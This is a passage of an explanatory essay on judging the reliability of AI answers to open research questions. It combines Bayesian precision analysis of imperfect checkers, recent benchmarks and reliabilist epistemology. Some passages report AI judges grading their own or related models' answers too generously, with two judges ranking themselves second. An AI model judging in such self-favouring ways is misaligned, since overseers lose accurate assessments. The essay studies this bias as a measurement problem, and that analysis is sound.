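# Assessing the reliability of AI answers to open questions when the base rate of correct answers is unknown

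## Why an unknown base rate makes reliability hard to judge

People usually measure an AI system's reliability by giving it questions they can already answer and counting how many it gets right. This method doesn't work for open questions, which have no accepted answer when the system answers them. Researchers now ask AI systems many open questions, especially in mathematics, and some of the answers have turned out to be correct. Estimating how many are correct without knowing the correct answers draws on epistemology (what makes a source reliable), the statistics of imperfect tests, and what experts report when they check the answers.

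Suppose an AI system gives 1,000 answers to open questions, and there is no answer key to grade them against. Instead, a checker, such as a human expert, a program or a second AI model (called a judge), passes some of the answers and fails the rest. We want to know how many of the passed answers are correct.

That depends on three numbers. The base rate, $b$, is the share of the 1,000 answers that are correct before any check. The checker's sensitivity, $s$, is the probability that it passes a correct answer, and its specificity, $t$, is the probability that it fails a wrong one. Correct answers that pass then make up a share $bs$ of the whole set, and wrong answers that pass make up a share $(1-b)(1-t)$. Precision is the share of passed answers that are correct:

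$$\text{precision} = \frac{bs}{bs + (1-b)(1-t)}$$

This is Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, with a pass from the checker as the evidence.

Take a checker with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and let only the base rate change.

| Base rate | Correct answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 90% |
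| 10% | 90 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 50% |
| 1% | 9 of 10 | 99 of 990 | about 8% |

In the bottom row, the checker still passes nine of the ten correct answers, but it also passes 99 of the 990 wrong ones, so its precision is only about 8%. Raising the sensitivity barely helps, since a checker that passed all ten correct answers would reach a precision of only 9%. Precision here depends mainly on specificity. To get back to 90% precision at a base rate of 1%, the checker could pass only about one in a thousand wrong answers.

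A base rate of 1% is plausible. In early 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* described a database of AI attempts at the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with success rates of one to two percent. Systems have improved since, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the 68 problems in Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, and four other systems solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom picked these from the harder and more interesting Erdős problems still open in August 2026.

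### What a test of the checker can supply

The same theorem has a second form that separates the checker from the answers. It uses odds, the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it is not, so that 10% becomes odds of 1 to 9:

$$\underbrace{\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}}}_{\text{posterior odds}} = \underbrace{\frac{b}{1-b}}_{\text{prior odds}} \times \underbrace{\frac{s}{1-t}}_{\text{likelihood ratio}}$$

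The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a given verdict is for a correct answer than for a wrong one. For a pass from the 90/90 checker, it is 0.9 divided by 0.1, or 9. Multiplying the prior odds by 9 turns 1 to 1 into 9 to 1, 1 to 9 into even odds, and 1 to 99 into 1 to 11. These results match the three rows of the table.

Testers can measure the likelihood ratio by feeding the checker answers whose correctness they already know. Sometimes they can estimate one part of it, the false positive rate $1-t$, without labelling answers by hand. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of misattributed numbers in papers written by AI research agents, does this by planting decoy values that are false by construction and counting how many the checker would certify. The estimate holds if the checker handles planted errors roughly as it handles natural ones. The prior odds depend on the answers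 being checked, so no test of the checker, however large, can measure them. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) makes the same distinction. True and false positive rates describe the checker alone, accuracy describes the answering system alone, and precision depends on both. The paper measures a checker's gain as precision minus the answering system's accuracy. For the 90/90 checker, that gain is 40 percentage points at a base rate of 50%, 40 at 10%, and 7 at 1%.

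Confusing the base rate with a checker's skill can make the checker look better than it is. *CLUE* (2025) compares its verification method with an AI judge that often passed wrong solutions. The judge seemed to improve when the solutions came from a stronger model, but only because more of them were correct, and a judge that tends to pass solutions will get those right. Similarly, a checker that fails every answer is 99% accurate if 1% of the answers are correct.

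A checker can do poorly on open questions even after a careful test on questions with known answers. For *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 500 unsolved questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and built a checker out of repeated prompts to OpenAI's o3 model. They first tested it on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions with known answers, where it had a precision of 31%, a sensitivity of 34% and an overall accuracy of 82%. These figures imply that about 13% of the answers were correct, specificity was about 89%, and the likelihood ratio of a pass was about 3. On the open questions, at least one AI answer passed for 144 of the 500. People could check 91 of the 144 and accepted 10, or 11%. That share may be too low because, as Nie and colleagues point out, it is easier to prove an answer wrong than right, so the checked cases lean towards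 wrong answers.

The checker also seems to have behaved differently on the open questions. On the exam, it had a sensitivity of 34% and a specificity of 89%. At those rates, it should pass between 11% and 34% of any set of answers, whatever the base rate. But it passed only 5% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers and 1.4% of Claude Opus 4's, so the two rates cannot both have held for these answers. Applying a likelihood ratio measured on test questions to open questions requires assuming that the ratio is the same for both.

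One way to avoid most of this problem is to use a check with a very large likelihood ratio. Adamczewski and Bloom accept only formal proofs, which are written in a language such as Lean so that a program can check every step. If a wrong proof almost never passes, a proof that passes is almost certainly correct at nearly any base rate. Requiring formal proofs lowers sensitivity, because a system may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean. It also limits which questions can be assessed, because many research questions cannot yet be stated in Lean.

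### Why nobody knows the base rate for open questions

The base rate of correct answers to open questions can't be looked up the way a hospital can look up how common a disease is before running a screening test. This is partly because of how questions come to be open. Anyone who tried to answer them failed, and whoever assembles a test set then usually selects the harder ones. Nie and colleagues started with about three million unanswered questions. They kept those that were at least two years old, had many views and votes, and had no answers at all, then used AI models to discard the ones that looked easy or ill-defined. After that last step, the estimated chance that GPT-4o could answer a question correctly fell from 51% to 14%. Another AI model produced the estimate, so the size of the fall is uncertain. But some questions are open only because nobody competent has tried them, which raises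 the base rate.

Small differences in how problems are selected can change the base rate a lot. In *OpenProblemBench*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave seven AI systems 82 unresolved problems from the research literature and had four AI judges review the results. According to one of the judges, GPT-6 Astra solved 8 of 36 physics problems and 1 of 46 mathematics problems. Li and colleagues attribute this difference largely to the choice of problems. The mathematics set included broad, long-standing conjectures, while many of the physics problems asked for an extension of a specified construction. A single base rate for "open problems" would therefore be inaccurate for both groups.

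Past results might help, but few people have kept a proper record of them. The mathematician Terence Tao, in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), complains that people announce successes and not failures, and often leave out the number of attempts, the computing power spent and the amount of human help. Adamczewski and Bloom call the announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts in October 2026 did have a rough denominator of about 4,000 problems posed, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The solved problems are also an unrepresentative sample. Tao explains in The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem* that systems working without human help are suited to the many obscure problems, a lot of which have straightforward solutions. A success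 rate on those problems is a poor guide to the success rate on famous ones.

Even a complete record would be out of date within months. On average, the four judges in Li and colleagues' study credited GPT-6 Astra with solving 14% of the problems and GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model from the same company, with solving 7%. The judges' verdicts don't establish that the solutions are correct, but a change of that size between two models would make one model's base rate a poor guide to the other's. The pool of questions also changes. Solved questions leave it, and the easy ones tend to be solved first, so the remaining questions are harder for the next system.

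### Three questions about reliability

So far, "reliability" has covered whether a particular answer is right, what share of a set of answers is right, and which of two systems is better. Answering one of these questions does not necessarily answer the others.

The share of correct answers in a set does not directly give the probability that a single answer is correct. Suppose the one judge's count for GPT-6 Astra is right, and 9 of the 82 answers are correct, 8 in physics and 1 in mathematics. The 90/90 checker's precision across all 82 is then about 53%, but a physics answer that passes is about 72% likely to be right, and a mathematics answer that passes only about 17%. Each figure is correct for its own group, but an individual answer belongs to many groups at once. It also comes with its own evidence, such as a proof that someone can read. Conversely, a valid formal proof can settle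 one answer without showing what share of the others are correct.

Comparing two systems can be much easier than either. The share of a system's answers that pass is $bs + (1-b)(1-t)$, which rearranges to $(1-t) + b(s+t-1)$. Give systems A and B the same questions and the same checker, and subtract:

$$\text{pass rate}_A - \text{pass rate}_B = (b_A - b_B)(s + t - 1)$$

The last bracket is positive whenever the checker passes correct answers more often than wrong ones. So the system with the higher pass rate is the one with more correct answers, apart from chance, and nobody needs to know either base rate or how good the checker is. If A passes 18% of the time and B passes 14%, the 90/90 checker would put their base rates at 10% and 5%. A worse checker with the same pass rates would give different base rates in the same order. (Anyone who does know $s$ and $t$ can solve for the base rate itself.)

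The argument assumes that $s$ and $t$ are the same for both systems, which is often untrue when the judge is an AI. Nie and colleagues found that Gemini rated its own answers too generously and that OpenAI's models did the same for one another's answers. When they ranked the answering systems using six checkers of varying strength, the order changed erratically from one checker to the next. Only the strongest checker reproduced the true ranking, and nobody could have confirmed that it had done so on open questions.

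*OpenProblemBench* gives a better result for first place and a similar one for the places below it. The four judges credit GPT-6 Astra with 15, 13, 9 and 9 solutions, so their estimates of its share of correct answers differ considerably. All four rank it first, including the three that other companies built. The order below it depends on the judge. As judges, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.8-Max each rank themselves second.

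McNemar's test, which Li and colleagues use to compare one model under two software set-ups, can also help judge whether that lead could be luck. The test ignores problems on which both contenders had the same outcome, since these don't show which is better, and calculates how often coin tosses would split the remaining problems at least as unevenly. In Li and colleagues' comparison, one problem was gained and three were lost, and coin tosses produce a split at least that uneven 62.5% of the time. Astra's narrowest lead is 9 solutions to 7, under the judge GLM-5.3. In the best case for Astra, the contenders differ on only two problems, both in its favour, and chance alone would produce a 2–0 split in either direction half the time. Its widest lead, 15 to 7, is much harder to attribute to chance, because the best case is an 8–0 split, which has a probability under 1% in either direction.

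The four judges' agreement adds some support for Astra's lead, but less than four separate tests would, because the judges all read the same submissions and may make the same errors. A stronger system might also write wrong proofs that are harder to catch, which would raise its pass rate under every judge. The Erdős problems largely avoid this concern because their solutions are checked by formal proof. Those results also favor Astra, but two solutions to none is thin evidence on its own. Astra is probably the best of the systems Li and colleagues tested on these problems, but its share of correct answers remains unknown.

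### Substitutes for an answer key

There is no such shortcut for the share itself. *The Verification Tax* (2026) proves a version of this for calibration, the match between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. Two possible worlds can have the same questions, answers, stated confidence and judge's assessments but differ in which answers are correct, so that the system is perfectly calibrated in one and badly calibrated in the other. An estimate that uses no true labels must be the same in both worlds, so in at least one it is off by at least half the difference between their calibration errors. The result covers AI judges and methods that ask a system the same question many times and look for agreement, but it concerns only the worst case. The paper's heading, that self-evaluation "provides zero information", goes further than the proof, since a judge may be quite informative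 in the actual world. But some assumption is needed to rule out the other world, and each substitute for an answer key relies on a different one.

| Substitute for an answer key | Assumption it needs |
|---|---|
| Stand-in questions, whose answers the testers know or will learn | Performance on the stand-ins predicts performance on open questions |
| Pass rates corrected for the checker's errors | The checker has the same sensitivity and specificity on open questions as in the test that measured them |
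| A rule that accepts some answers and caps the share of wrong ones | New answers resemble, statistically, the graded answers that set the rule |
| Agreement and disagreement among checkers or systems | Conditional independence: once the correctness of an answer is fixed, one checker's verdict tells nothing about another's |
| Scores for answers based on other answers | The other answers carry information about the truth, and do not all share the same errors |
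| The system's own confidence and consistency | Calibration on familiar questions carries over to open ones |
| Expert review of a sample | The sample represents the whole set, and the experts judge correctly |
| Formal proof | The formal statement means what the open question asks, and the proof-checking program is sound |

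## What counts as reliable: process reliabilism and veritism

Most substitutes for an answer key are meant to estimate the share of a system's answers that are correct. Philosophers disagree about whether that share is what makes an answer reasonable to believe, and about which answers should count towards it. Much of the debate goes back to the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held two related views. Process reliabilism holds that an individual belief is justified when it comes from a process that produces mostly true beliefs. Veritism judges methods and practices of inquiry by how much true belief they produce.

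### Process reliabilism and the truth ratio

Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, arrives at process reliabilism by rejecting definitions of justification that ignore where a belief came from. In one of his counterexamples, a man called Nelson believes a very complex mathematical truth because of confused reasoning or a hasty guess. Nelson can't be wrong, since a true mathematical statement could not have been false, but he still isn't justified. Goldman concludes that justification depends on what causes or sustains a belief, and that the right kind of cause is a process that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones.

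The usual measure of this tendency is the truth ratio, the share of the beliefs a process produces that are true. Goldman leaves open whether the believer knows that the process is reliable or can give any argument for the belief. So someone could be justified in believing an AI system's answer without understanding how the system reached it. It may also be impossible to tell whether the belief is justified, because defining reliability doesn't provide a way to measure it.

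The truth ratio depends on the base rate, but how strongly varies with exactly what the user believes. Suppose the checker with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity assesses 1,000 answers, of which 10 are correct.

| What the user believes | True beliefs | Truth ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer | 10 of 1,000 | 1% |
| Every answer that passes the checker | 9 of 108 | about 8% |
| Every verdict of the checker, pass or fail | 900 of 1,000 | 90% |

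If half of the answers were correct instead, the three truth ratios would be 50%, 90% and 90%, with only the last unchanged. When most answers are wrong, a user who accepts every verdict mostly learns that wrong answers are wrong, which is true but not very useful.

Olsson (2011), in *A Simulation Approach to Veritistic Social Epistemology*, calls a practice "truth invariant" if it works equally well whichever answer is true. Asking a competent meteorologist about tomorrow's weather is truth invariant, because she is as likely to be right when it rains as when it is sunny. Asking someone who always predicts rain is not, because the prediction is correct only when it rains. Olsson thinks nearly all the practices epistemologists discuss are truth invariant, but accepts that many medical tests are not.

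Like medical tests, AI checkers can have different error rates for positive and negative cases. Nie and colleagues' checker was much better at failing wrong answers than at passing correct ones. If only 1% of the exam answers had been correct, the same sensitivity and specificity would have made its verdicts more reliable overall, raising accuracy from 82% to 88%. But its passes would have been much less reliable, because the share of passed answers that were correct (its precision) would have fallen from 31% to 3%.

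Sensitivity and specificity need not change with the base rate, because testers calculate sensitivity from only the correct answers and specificity from only the wrong ones. But someone deciding whether to believe an answer that passed the test still needs the truth ratio.

### Which process, and over which questions

Calculating a truth ratio requires deciding which beliefs came from the same process. This is difficult because the process behind any single belief fits many descriptions, with different truth ratios. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed this difficulty, known as the generality problem, in 1998. When GPT-6 Astra answers a physics problem from *OpenProblemBench*, it is answering both an open problem (11% correct, according to one of the judges) and an open physics problem (22%). The definition of reliability doesn't determine which figure to use.

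*The Adequacy of Alvin Goldman's Reliabilist Theory of Justified Belief*, a thesis that defends Goldman, explains why a very narrow or very broad description of the process that produced a belief doesn't help. If the description is so narrow that it fits only one belief, the truth ratio is 100% when the belief is true and 0% when it is false, so every true belief is justified, including Nelson's. If the description is very broad, such as "believing what an AI system says", every belief that fits it is equally justified, however careful the work behind the answer.

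Philosophers have proposed ways to choose the description. Juan Comesaña classifies a process by the evidence on which the person bases the belief. Martin Jönsson uses the way people ordinarily describe how someone came to believe something, and found in experiments that these descriptions largely agree. Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, applies both proposals to people who believe something solely because an AI system reports it. Their evidence is that the system said so, and other people would describe how they came to believe it in the same way. Both proposals therefore select a broad description, which covers everything the system might say.

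Buijsman argues that such a broad process is almost never reliable if every possible input counts. His main example is a user who believes what an image recognition system reports about a picture she can't see. On test images, a good system is right more than 90% of the time. But the possible inputs also include images of pure static, which most systems would still label as some object, and photographs with tiny alterations, one of which made a system classify a yellow bus as an ostrich. Realistic pictures can cause errors too. In one experiment, a system recognized vehicles perfectly in their usual positions but misclassified 97% of the possible poses, labeling an overturned school bus as a snowplow, for example. A process can also become unreliable over time. Programs that predicted demand for products worked well until the covid-19 pandemic changed what people bought.

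Buijsman still thinks people can get justified beliefs from these systems, because the systems do well on the inputs they usually receive. He concludes that reliability should depend only on cases with inputs similar to the actual one, restricted further by what the resulting belief is about. A vision system could then be reliable about a bus on its wheels but unreliable about a bus on its side.

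For open questions, this range is hard to test. Testers can grade a system on solved questions, but they would need to know that these resemble the open question in the ways that affect the system's accuracy. Whether a question has been solved may itself affect accuracy, because people have usually solved the easier questions first and the system may have seen the solutions in training. Buijsman's proposal gives a good reason to distrust an accuracy figure from a set of dissimilar questions, but it can't show which set is similar enough.

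Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, doubts that a truth ratio for a chatbot makes sense. A figure for ChatGPT would imply nothing about Gemini. It might not even hold for ChatGPT a week later, because developers keep adjusting their models and sometimes fix only the one embarrassing answer that users complained about. The rate of true answers also depends on the topic and the wording of the prompt. These are good reasons not to quote a single percentage for a chatbot. But one version of a model, with a fixed prompt and a fixed set of questions, does have a truth ratio, and Li and colleagues tried to estimate that kind of figure in *OpenProblemBench*. Magnus's argument mainly limits how far the result applies to other models, prompts and questions.

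### Computational reliabilism

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek adapted process reliabilism to computer simulations in 2018, calling their version computational reliabilism, and Durán later extended it to some forms of machine learning. They were responding to the problem of epistemic opacity, which is that nobody can check all the steps by which a complex program reaches a result. In their view, a person's belief in a result is justified if a reliable computational process led to it, even if nobody has checked every step.

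Unlike Goldman, Durán and Formanek require people who rely on a program to be able to give reasons for thinking it reliable. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) lists the four sources that Durán and Formanek recommend for such reasons: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful uses, and expert knowledge.

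Each source is weaker when the program answers open questions. Validation usually compares outputs with known results, so it needs an answer key for at least some questions. A history of successes is informative only if someone also recorded the failures, which is rare for open problems. Robustness analysis, which tests whether a result stays the same when the set-up changes, doesn't need an answer key, but a system can give the same wrong answer every time. Experts can examine the answer itself, but they may find it hard to assess an answer that nobody has reached before.

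Schmidt and Blatt mainly criticize Durán and Formanek for attributing reliability to the program alone, when a belief also depends on what the user does with the output. In their example, a robot's screen shows the label "door, 100%". An inexperienced operator may conclude that the object is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more cautious. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable process for one person and an unreliable process for another. Schmidt and Blatt note that Durán partly accepted this in 2025, when he wrote that the process is broader than the algorithm and includes the setting in which people design, use and maintain it, but they think he did not work out the consequences.

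The criticism seems correct, and the table of truth ratios above is a simple example. The system and the checker are the same in all three rows, but the truth ratio ranges from 1% to 90% depending on what the user decides to believe. Program accuracy is still worth measuring, and Schmidt and Blatt treat it as a separate quantity, which they call "computer reliability".

They also object that computational reliabilism has no threshold for when a process is reliable enough, and they argue that the threshold should rise with the moral stakes. The base rate affects how hard any threshold is to meet. Suppose the stakes are high and a user wants 95% of the answers she believes to be correct, which is odds of 19 to 1. If half of the answers are correct before the check, a pass needs a likelihood ratio of 19. At a base rate of 10% it needs 171, and at 1% it needs 1,881. A user who doesn't know the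 base rate therefore can't tell how good a checker she needs, even if she has decided how often she is willing to be wrong.

### Veritism and V-value

Goldman developed veritism in *Knowledge in a Social World* (1999). As Olsson explains it, he measures V-value (short for veritistic value), which is a person's degree of belief in the true answer to a question that interests them. If Mary is 80% confident that it will rain tomorrow, her V-value is 0.8 if it rains and 0.2 if it doesn't. A group's V-value is its members' average, and a practice is good to the extent that it raises V-value across the situations in which people might use it. In one of Goldman's examples, four people begin with degrees of belief of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.2 in a true statement and end with 0.7, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8. The third person moves away from the truth, but the group's V-value rises from 0.55 to 0.75.

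V-value counts a system's power, the share of all the questions that it answers correctly, which the truth ratio leaves out. Suppose one AI system answers all 100 questions in a set and gets 60 right, while another answers only 20 and gets 19 right. The second system is more reliable, with a truth ratio of 95% against 60%, but the first has more power, 60% against 19%. A system that answered one easy question correctly and then stopped would rank above both on truth ratio alone.

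Goldman also considered a simpler score that combines reliability and power: 1 for believing the true answer, 0 for rejecting it and 0.5 for suspending judgment. For someone who believes whatever the systems answer and otherwise suspends judgment, the first system scores 60. The cautious one scores 59, with 19 points for its correct answers and 40 for the 80 questions it did not answer. The cautious system would be ahead if suspending judgment earned 0.52 instead of 0.5. The half point also matters a great deal for hard open problems, where a system that answers all 100 questions and gets one right would score 1, while a system that answers none would score 50. Someone looking for new mathematical results might still prefer the system that answers all 100, if a good checker can find the one correct answer.

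Veritism is difficult to apply when nobody knows the true answers, because then nobody can calculate a V-value. Goldman replied that it is still useful to be clear about the goal, just as an employer should specify the qualifications for a job even if it is hard to tell who has them. Olsson disagrees, arguing that a company wastes its time writing criteria if it cannot tell whether any candidate meets them.

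Olsson answers that the value of a practice often doesn't depend on which answer is true, so a theorist can work out that value without knowing the answer. His computer program Laputa does this by simulating thousands of random social networks. It stipulates that a statement is true, lets the simulated people investigate and talk to each other, and measures the change in their average belief in the truth, or V-value. When they said what they believed, V-value rose by about 0.29, out of a possible 0.5. When they lied, it still rose by about 0.10, because listeners gradually learned to treat a liar's statements as evidence for the opposite. So a source can be very inaccurate and still be useful to someone who knows how inaccurate it is.

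If a practice works better for one answer than for the other, Olsson calculates its V-value for each answer and averages the two, weighting each by its probability. For a medical test, those probabilities can come from known frequencies, such as the roughly 1% of elderly people who have Parkinson's disease. For an AI system's answers to open questions, the weights depend on the base rate of correct answers, which is unknown. But if a practice raises V-value both when the answer is correct and when it is wrong, it raises the average whatever the weights are.

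### The Goldman–Shaked theorem

Goldman and Shaked (1991) proved that an experiment raises a person's expected V-value, whether the statement it tests is true or false, if she updates by Bayes' theorem and knows accurately how likely each possible result is in either case. Her prior, the degree of belief she starts with, can be anything except 0 or 1. The only exception is an experiment in which each result is equally likely whether the statement is true or false.

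With a checker, the proof is short. Let $p$ be the user's prior that an answer is correct, and let $m = ps + (1-p)(1-t)$ be how likely she thinks a pass is. Suppose the answer is in fact correct. It passes with probability $s$, after which her belief becomes $ps/m$, and it fails with probability $1-s$, after which her belief becomes $p(1-s)/(1-m)$. Her expected belief in the truth is therefore

$$s\cdot\frac{ps}{m} + (1-s)\cdot\frac{p(1-s)}{1-m} = p\left[1 + \frac{(s-m)^2}{m(1-m)}\right]$$

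The last term is a square divided by a positive number, so it can't be negative, and the expected belief is never below $p$. If the answer is wrong, the same steps give $1-p$ multiplied by a bracket of the same form, with $1-t$ in place of $s$.

If a user's prior that an answer is correct is 0.2, a pass from the 90/90 checker raises that belief to 0.69, and a fail lowers it to 0.03. If the answer is correct, she sees a pass 90% of the time, and her expected belief in the truth rises from 0.2 to about 0.63. If the answer is wrong, her initial belief that it is wrong is 0.8. She then sees a fail 90% of the time, and her expected belief in the truth rises to about 0.91. She can therefore know, without knowing the base rate, that her average gain is between 0.11 and 0.43.

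This argument needs accurate likelihoods instead of the base rate, and its result can reverse if the likelihoods are inaccurate. They would be inaccurate if, for example, the checker passed 50% of wrong answers but the user assumed it passed 10%.

| | Belief in the truth before the check | After, if 10% of wrong answers pass, as assumed | After, if 50% of wrong answers pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is correct | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
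| The answer is wrong | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.64 |

For wrong answers, the checker now takes her further from the truth. She gains on average if the base rate of correct answers is above about 27% and loses if it is below, so the base rate matters again when the likelihoods are wrong. She has some room for error, because wrong answers would have to pass about 26% of the time before she began to lose on them. But Nie and colleagues' results suggest that a checker's error rates can change when it moves from exam questions to open ones.

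Fallis (2002), in *Goldman on probabilistic inference*, makes two objections to the theorem's importance: accurate likelihoods are harder to get than Goldman implies, and an expected move towards the truth is less valuable than it sounds. The false passes above show why the first objection matters.

An average gain can mean little in practice. Suppose the likelihoods are still accurate but only 1% of the answers are correct. The user's belief in the truth rises on average, but all of the improvement comes from answers that fail the check. She assigns a probability of 0.69 to answers that pass, but only 8% of them are correct. Among those answers, her average belief in the truth drops from 0.75 to 0.34. Someone who consults the checker to find answers to use will mostly act on the ones that pass, and the theorem doesn't guarantee a gain on those.

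The theorem also depends on how one measures closeness to the truth. In *Further results on inquiry and truth possession*, Fallis and Liddell (2002) argue that scientists should accept only proper scoring rules, which give people no reason to exaggerate their confidence. V-value is not a proper scoring rule, because someone who is 70% confident maximizes her expected V-value by claiming to be certain. Fallis and Liddell show that the guarantee fails for every proper scoring rule that has upper and lower limits. Only a "subjective" guarantee remains, which is that the user expects to gain, judging by her own prior.

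The Brier score is a common rule of this kind. In the version where higher is better, it is 1 minus the square of the difference between someone's belief and the truth. For the user with a prior of 0.2 and accurate likelihoods, the expected score rises from 0.36 to 0.82 if the answer is correct. If the answer is wrong, it falls slightly, from 0.96 to 0.95, because the occasional false pass leaves her far from the truth and squaring gives large errors more weight. This small loss matters because most answers to open questions may be wrong. If the base rate is below about 1.8%, the checker makes her less accurate on average, even though she knows exactly how good it is and expects to gain based on her own estimate of 20%. This is a realistic possibility, since success rates of 1% to 2% have occurred on Erdős problems.

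### Where the prior comes from

The example goes wrong because a prior of 20% is far too high when 1% of the answers are correct. Bayesians, who treat degrees of belief as probabilities, have long disagreed about what someone should believe before seeing any evidence. This is called the problem of the priors. Subjective Bayesians accept any prior that obeys the laws of probability. Others recommend spreading belief evenly over the possibilities, but then the result depends on how one divides them up. An AI answer would have a one-half probability of being correct if the possibilities were "correct" and "wrong", but only one third if "wrong" were split into "wrong because of a false step" and "wrong because of a misread question".

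In *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian* (2026), Beddor proposes a reliabilist solution, on which a prior is justified only if its reliability score is high enough. This score is the prior's average accuracy across all situations relevantly similar to the actual one. If accuracy is measured by the Brier score or any other strictly proper rule, the best possible prior for a statement equals the share of similar situations in which the statement is true. Beddor also proves that, under certain conditions, a person with the best prior can't do better than to update it by Bayes' theorem. Someone with a bad prior would do better to update from the best one, although her own beliefs would not lead her to expect this.

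On Beddor's account, the best prior for an AI answer being correct is the base rate of correct answers among relevantly similar ones. This explains what is wrong with the user's prior of 20%, since a pass should have raised her confidence from 1% to 8% instead of from 20% to 69%. But she can't work out the base rate from this account. The phrase "relevantly similar" also brings back the generality problem, because one answer can be similar to several groups of answers with different base rates.

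Beddor suggests that "high enough" means the highest score the person can achieve. If so, a user who cannot learn the base rate might be justified in holding a prior that is badly wrong. That may be a fair judgment of the user, but it is little help in deciding whether to rely on the answer.

### Bootstrapping and ignored evidence

Reliabilism also seems to make it too easy to learn that a source is reliable. Jonathan Vogel raised this objection in 2000 with the example of Roxanne, who has never checked whether her car's fuel gauge works. Each day she reads "full", believes the tank is full, and notes that the gauge was right. After a week she concludes that the gauge is reliable. If it is, each step of her reasoning uses a reliable process, so a reliabilist seems to have to accept her conclusion. Stewart Cohen raised a similar problem about someone who uses color vision to confirm that color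 vision works. Philosophers call this reasoning bootstrapping. A user could do the same with an AI system by believing its answers to 100 open questions, counting 100 correct answers, and concluding that the system never makes mistakes.

Jonathan Weisberg replied in 2010 with a rule against this kind of feedback. Roughly, a conclusion can't gain support from intermediate steps if the original evidence doesn't support it to the same degree. Beddor derives the rule from Bayesian updating. Roxanne's only evidence is what the gauge displayed, so the readings should raise her confidence in the gauge only to the extent that she already thought a working gauge was more likely than a broken one to produce them. In the AI example, an accurate system and an inaccurate one would each have produced 100 answers, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the user's opinion of the system shouldn't change.

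This reply seems right, but the content of the answers can still count as evidence. For example, two answers that contradict each other can't both be correct. A model's grades of its own answers may also be informative, if it passes correct answers more often than wrong ones. But someone has to use outside evidence to measure how much more often, because a model's own ratings can't show that they are too generous, as Gemini's were in Nie and colleagues' study.

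Reliabilism has a related difficulty with evidence that people ignore. In Beddor's example, a man sees a blue sculpture, and the curator tells him that it is white with blue light on it. The curator is mistaken, but the man has no way of knowing that, and he ignores her. His eyesight is excellent, so process reliabilism implies that he is still justified in believing the sculpture is blue. Similarly, a user might keep believing an answer that passed a very accurate checker after a mathematician reports an error in it. Beddor again responds that these people fail to update on everything they have learned, even though a better process was available to them. A checker's good record therefore doesn't justify ignoring objections to a particular answer.

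### Reliable answers without understanding

In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2024) distinguishes reliable justification, which comes from a reliable source of correct answers, from reflective justification, which requires access to the reasons why a statement is true. Hila argues that only reflective justification produces knowledge, and that language models can provide only the reliable kind. If people get correct answers without effort, they have less reason to work out why the answers are correct, and over time a society could lose the ability to judge answers.

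Goldman's account contains a reply to the claim about knowledge, because he leaves open whether someone with a justified belief can explain its justification. Much of what people ordinarily count as knowledge would fail Hila's stricter test. For example, most people who believe a famous theorem have never read its proof. Hila accepts that nobody can check everything personally, and asks people who lack the reasons for a claim to evaluate the reliability of its source instead.

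Open questions make Hila's objection harder to answer. Hila describes language models as passing on information that people have already established reasons for. When someone takes a proved theorem on trust, some mathematician has understood the proof. If an AI system answers an open question and nobody can follow its argument, there may be no one who has the reasons for the answer, and people can only evaluate the source.

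A veritist can explain part of the value of understanding by the true beliefs it leads to. People who understand an argument can find errors that a checker missed, and can often use the same idea to answer other questions. On this view, a correct answer that nobody understands is worth less because it leads to fewer true beliefs later, although it is no less likely to be true. Anyone who values understanding for its own sake will find this explanation incomplete, since V-value measures only how strongly people believe the true answer.

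## Testing on questions whose answers are known to the testers

The most direct way to estimate a base rate is to grade an AI system on stand-in questions, whose answers the testers know and the system doesn't, and to assume that it does about as well on open questions. Its success rate on the stand-ins can then serve as the base rate $b$ in the precision formula. The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the stand-ins resemble open questions, so the testers face a practical version of Buijsman's problem of which cases count as similar.

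Testers use three main kinds of stand-in for open questions. Some are problems with solutions that researchers have not published. Others were settled only after the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data end. The rest are easier questions, and testers extrapolate from the results to harder ones.

### Unpublished problems: First Proof

In the First Proof project, research mathematicians test AI systems on their own unpublished results. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the round completed in June 2026. The organizers collected ten problems from mathematicians' current work, in fields from computability theory to metric geometry. Each had a proof of at most eight pages that a referee had checked and that had never appeared in public. In April, the contributors tried the problems on models including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro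 and Claude Opus 4.7, which solved none of the ten. The organizers dropped two other candidate problems because existing results almost settled them.

The organizers then ran four systems themselves, allowing each system one attempt, up to 24 hours and no human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt. The other three were harnesses, programs that call AI models many times and have them check and improve the work: ProofCouncil (from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University), the UCLA Moonshot Harness and Princeton's Momus. The four systems produced 39 solutions instead of 40, because errors on OpenAI's side stopped ProofCouncil from submitting anything for problem 6.

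About 30 expert referees graded the solutions, with two or three reading each one. They didn't know which system had written what, since the organizers had replaced the systems' names with random animal names. There were four possible grades:

- essentially flawless, if any complaints were only about style
- minor revisions, if there were a few errors that an expert could readily correct
- major revisions, if fixing a flaw would take significant work
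- reject, if the strategy was not clearly salvageable

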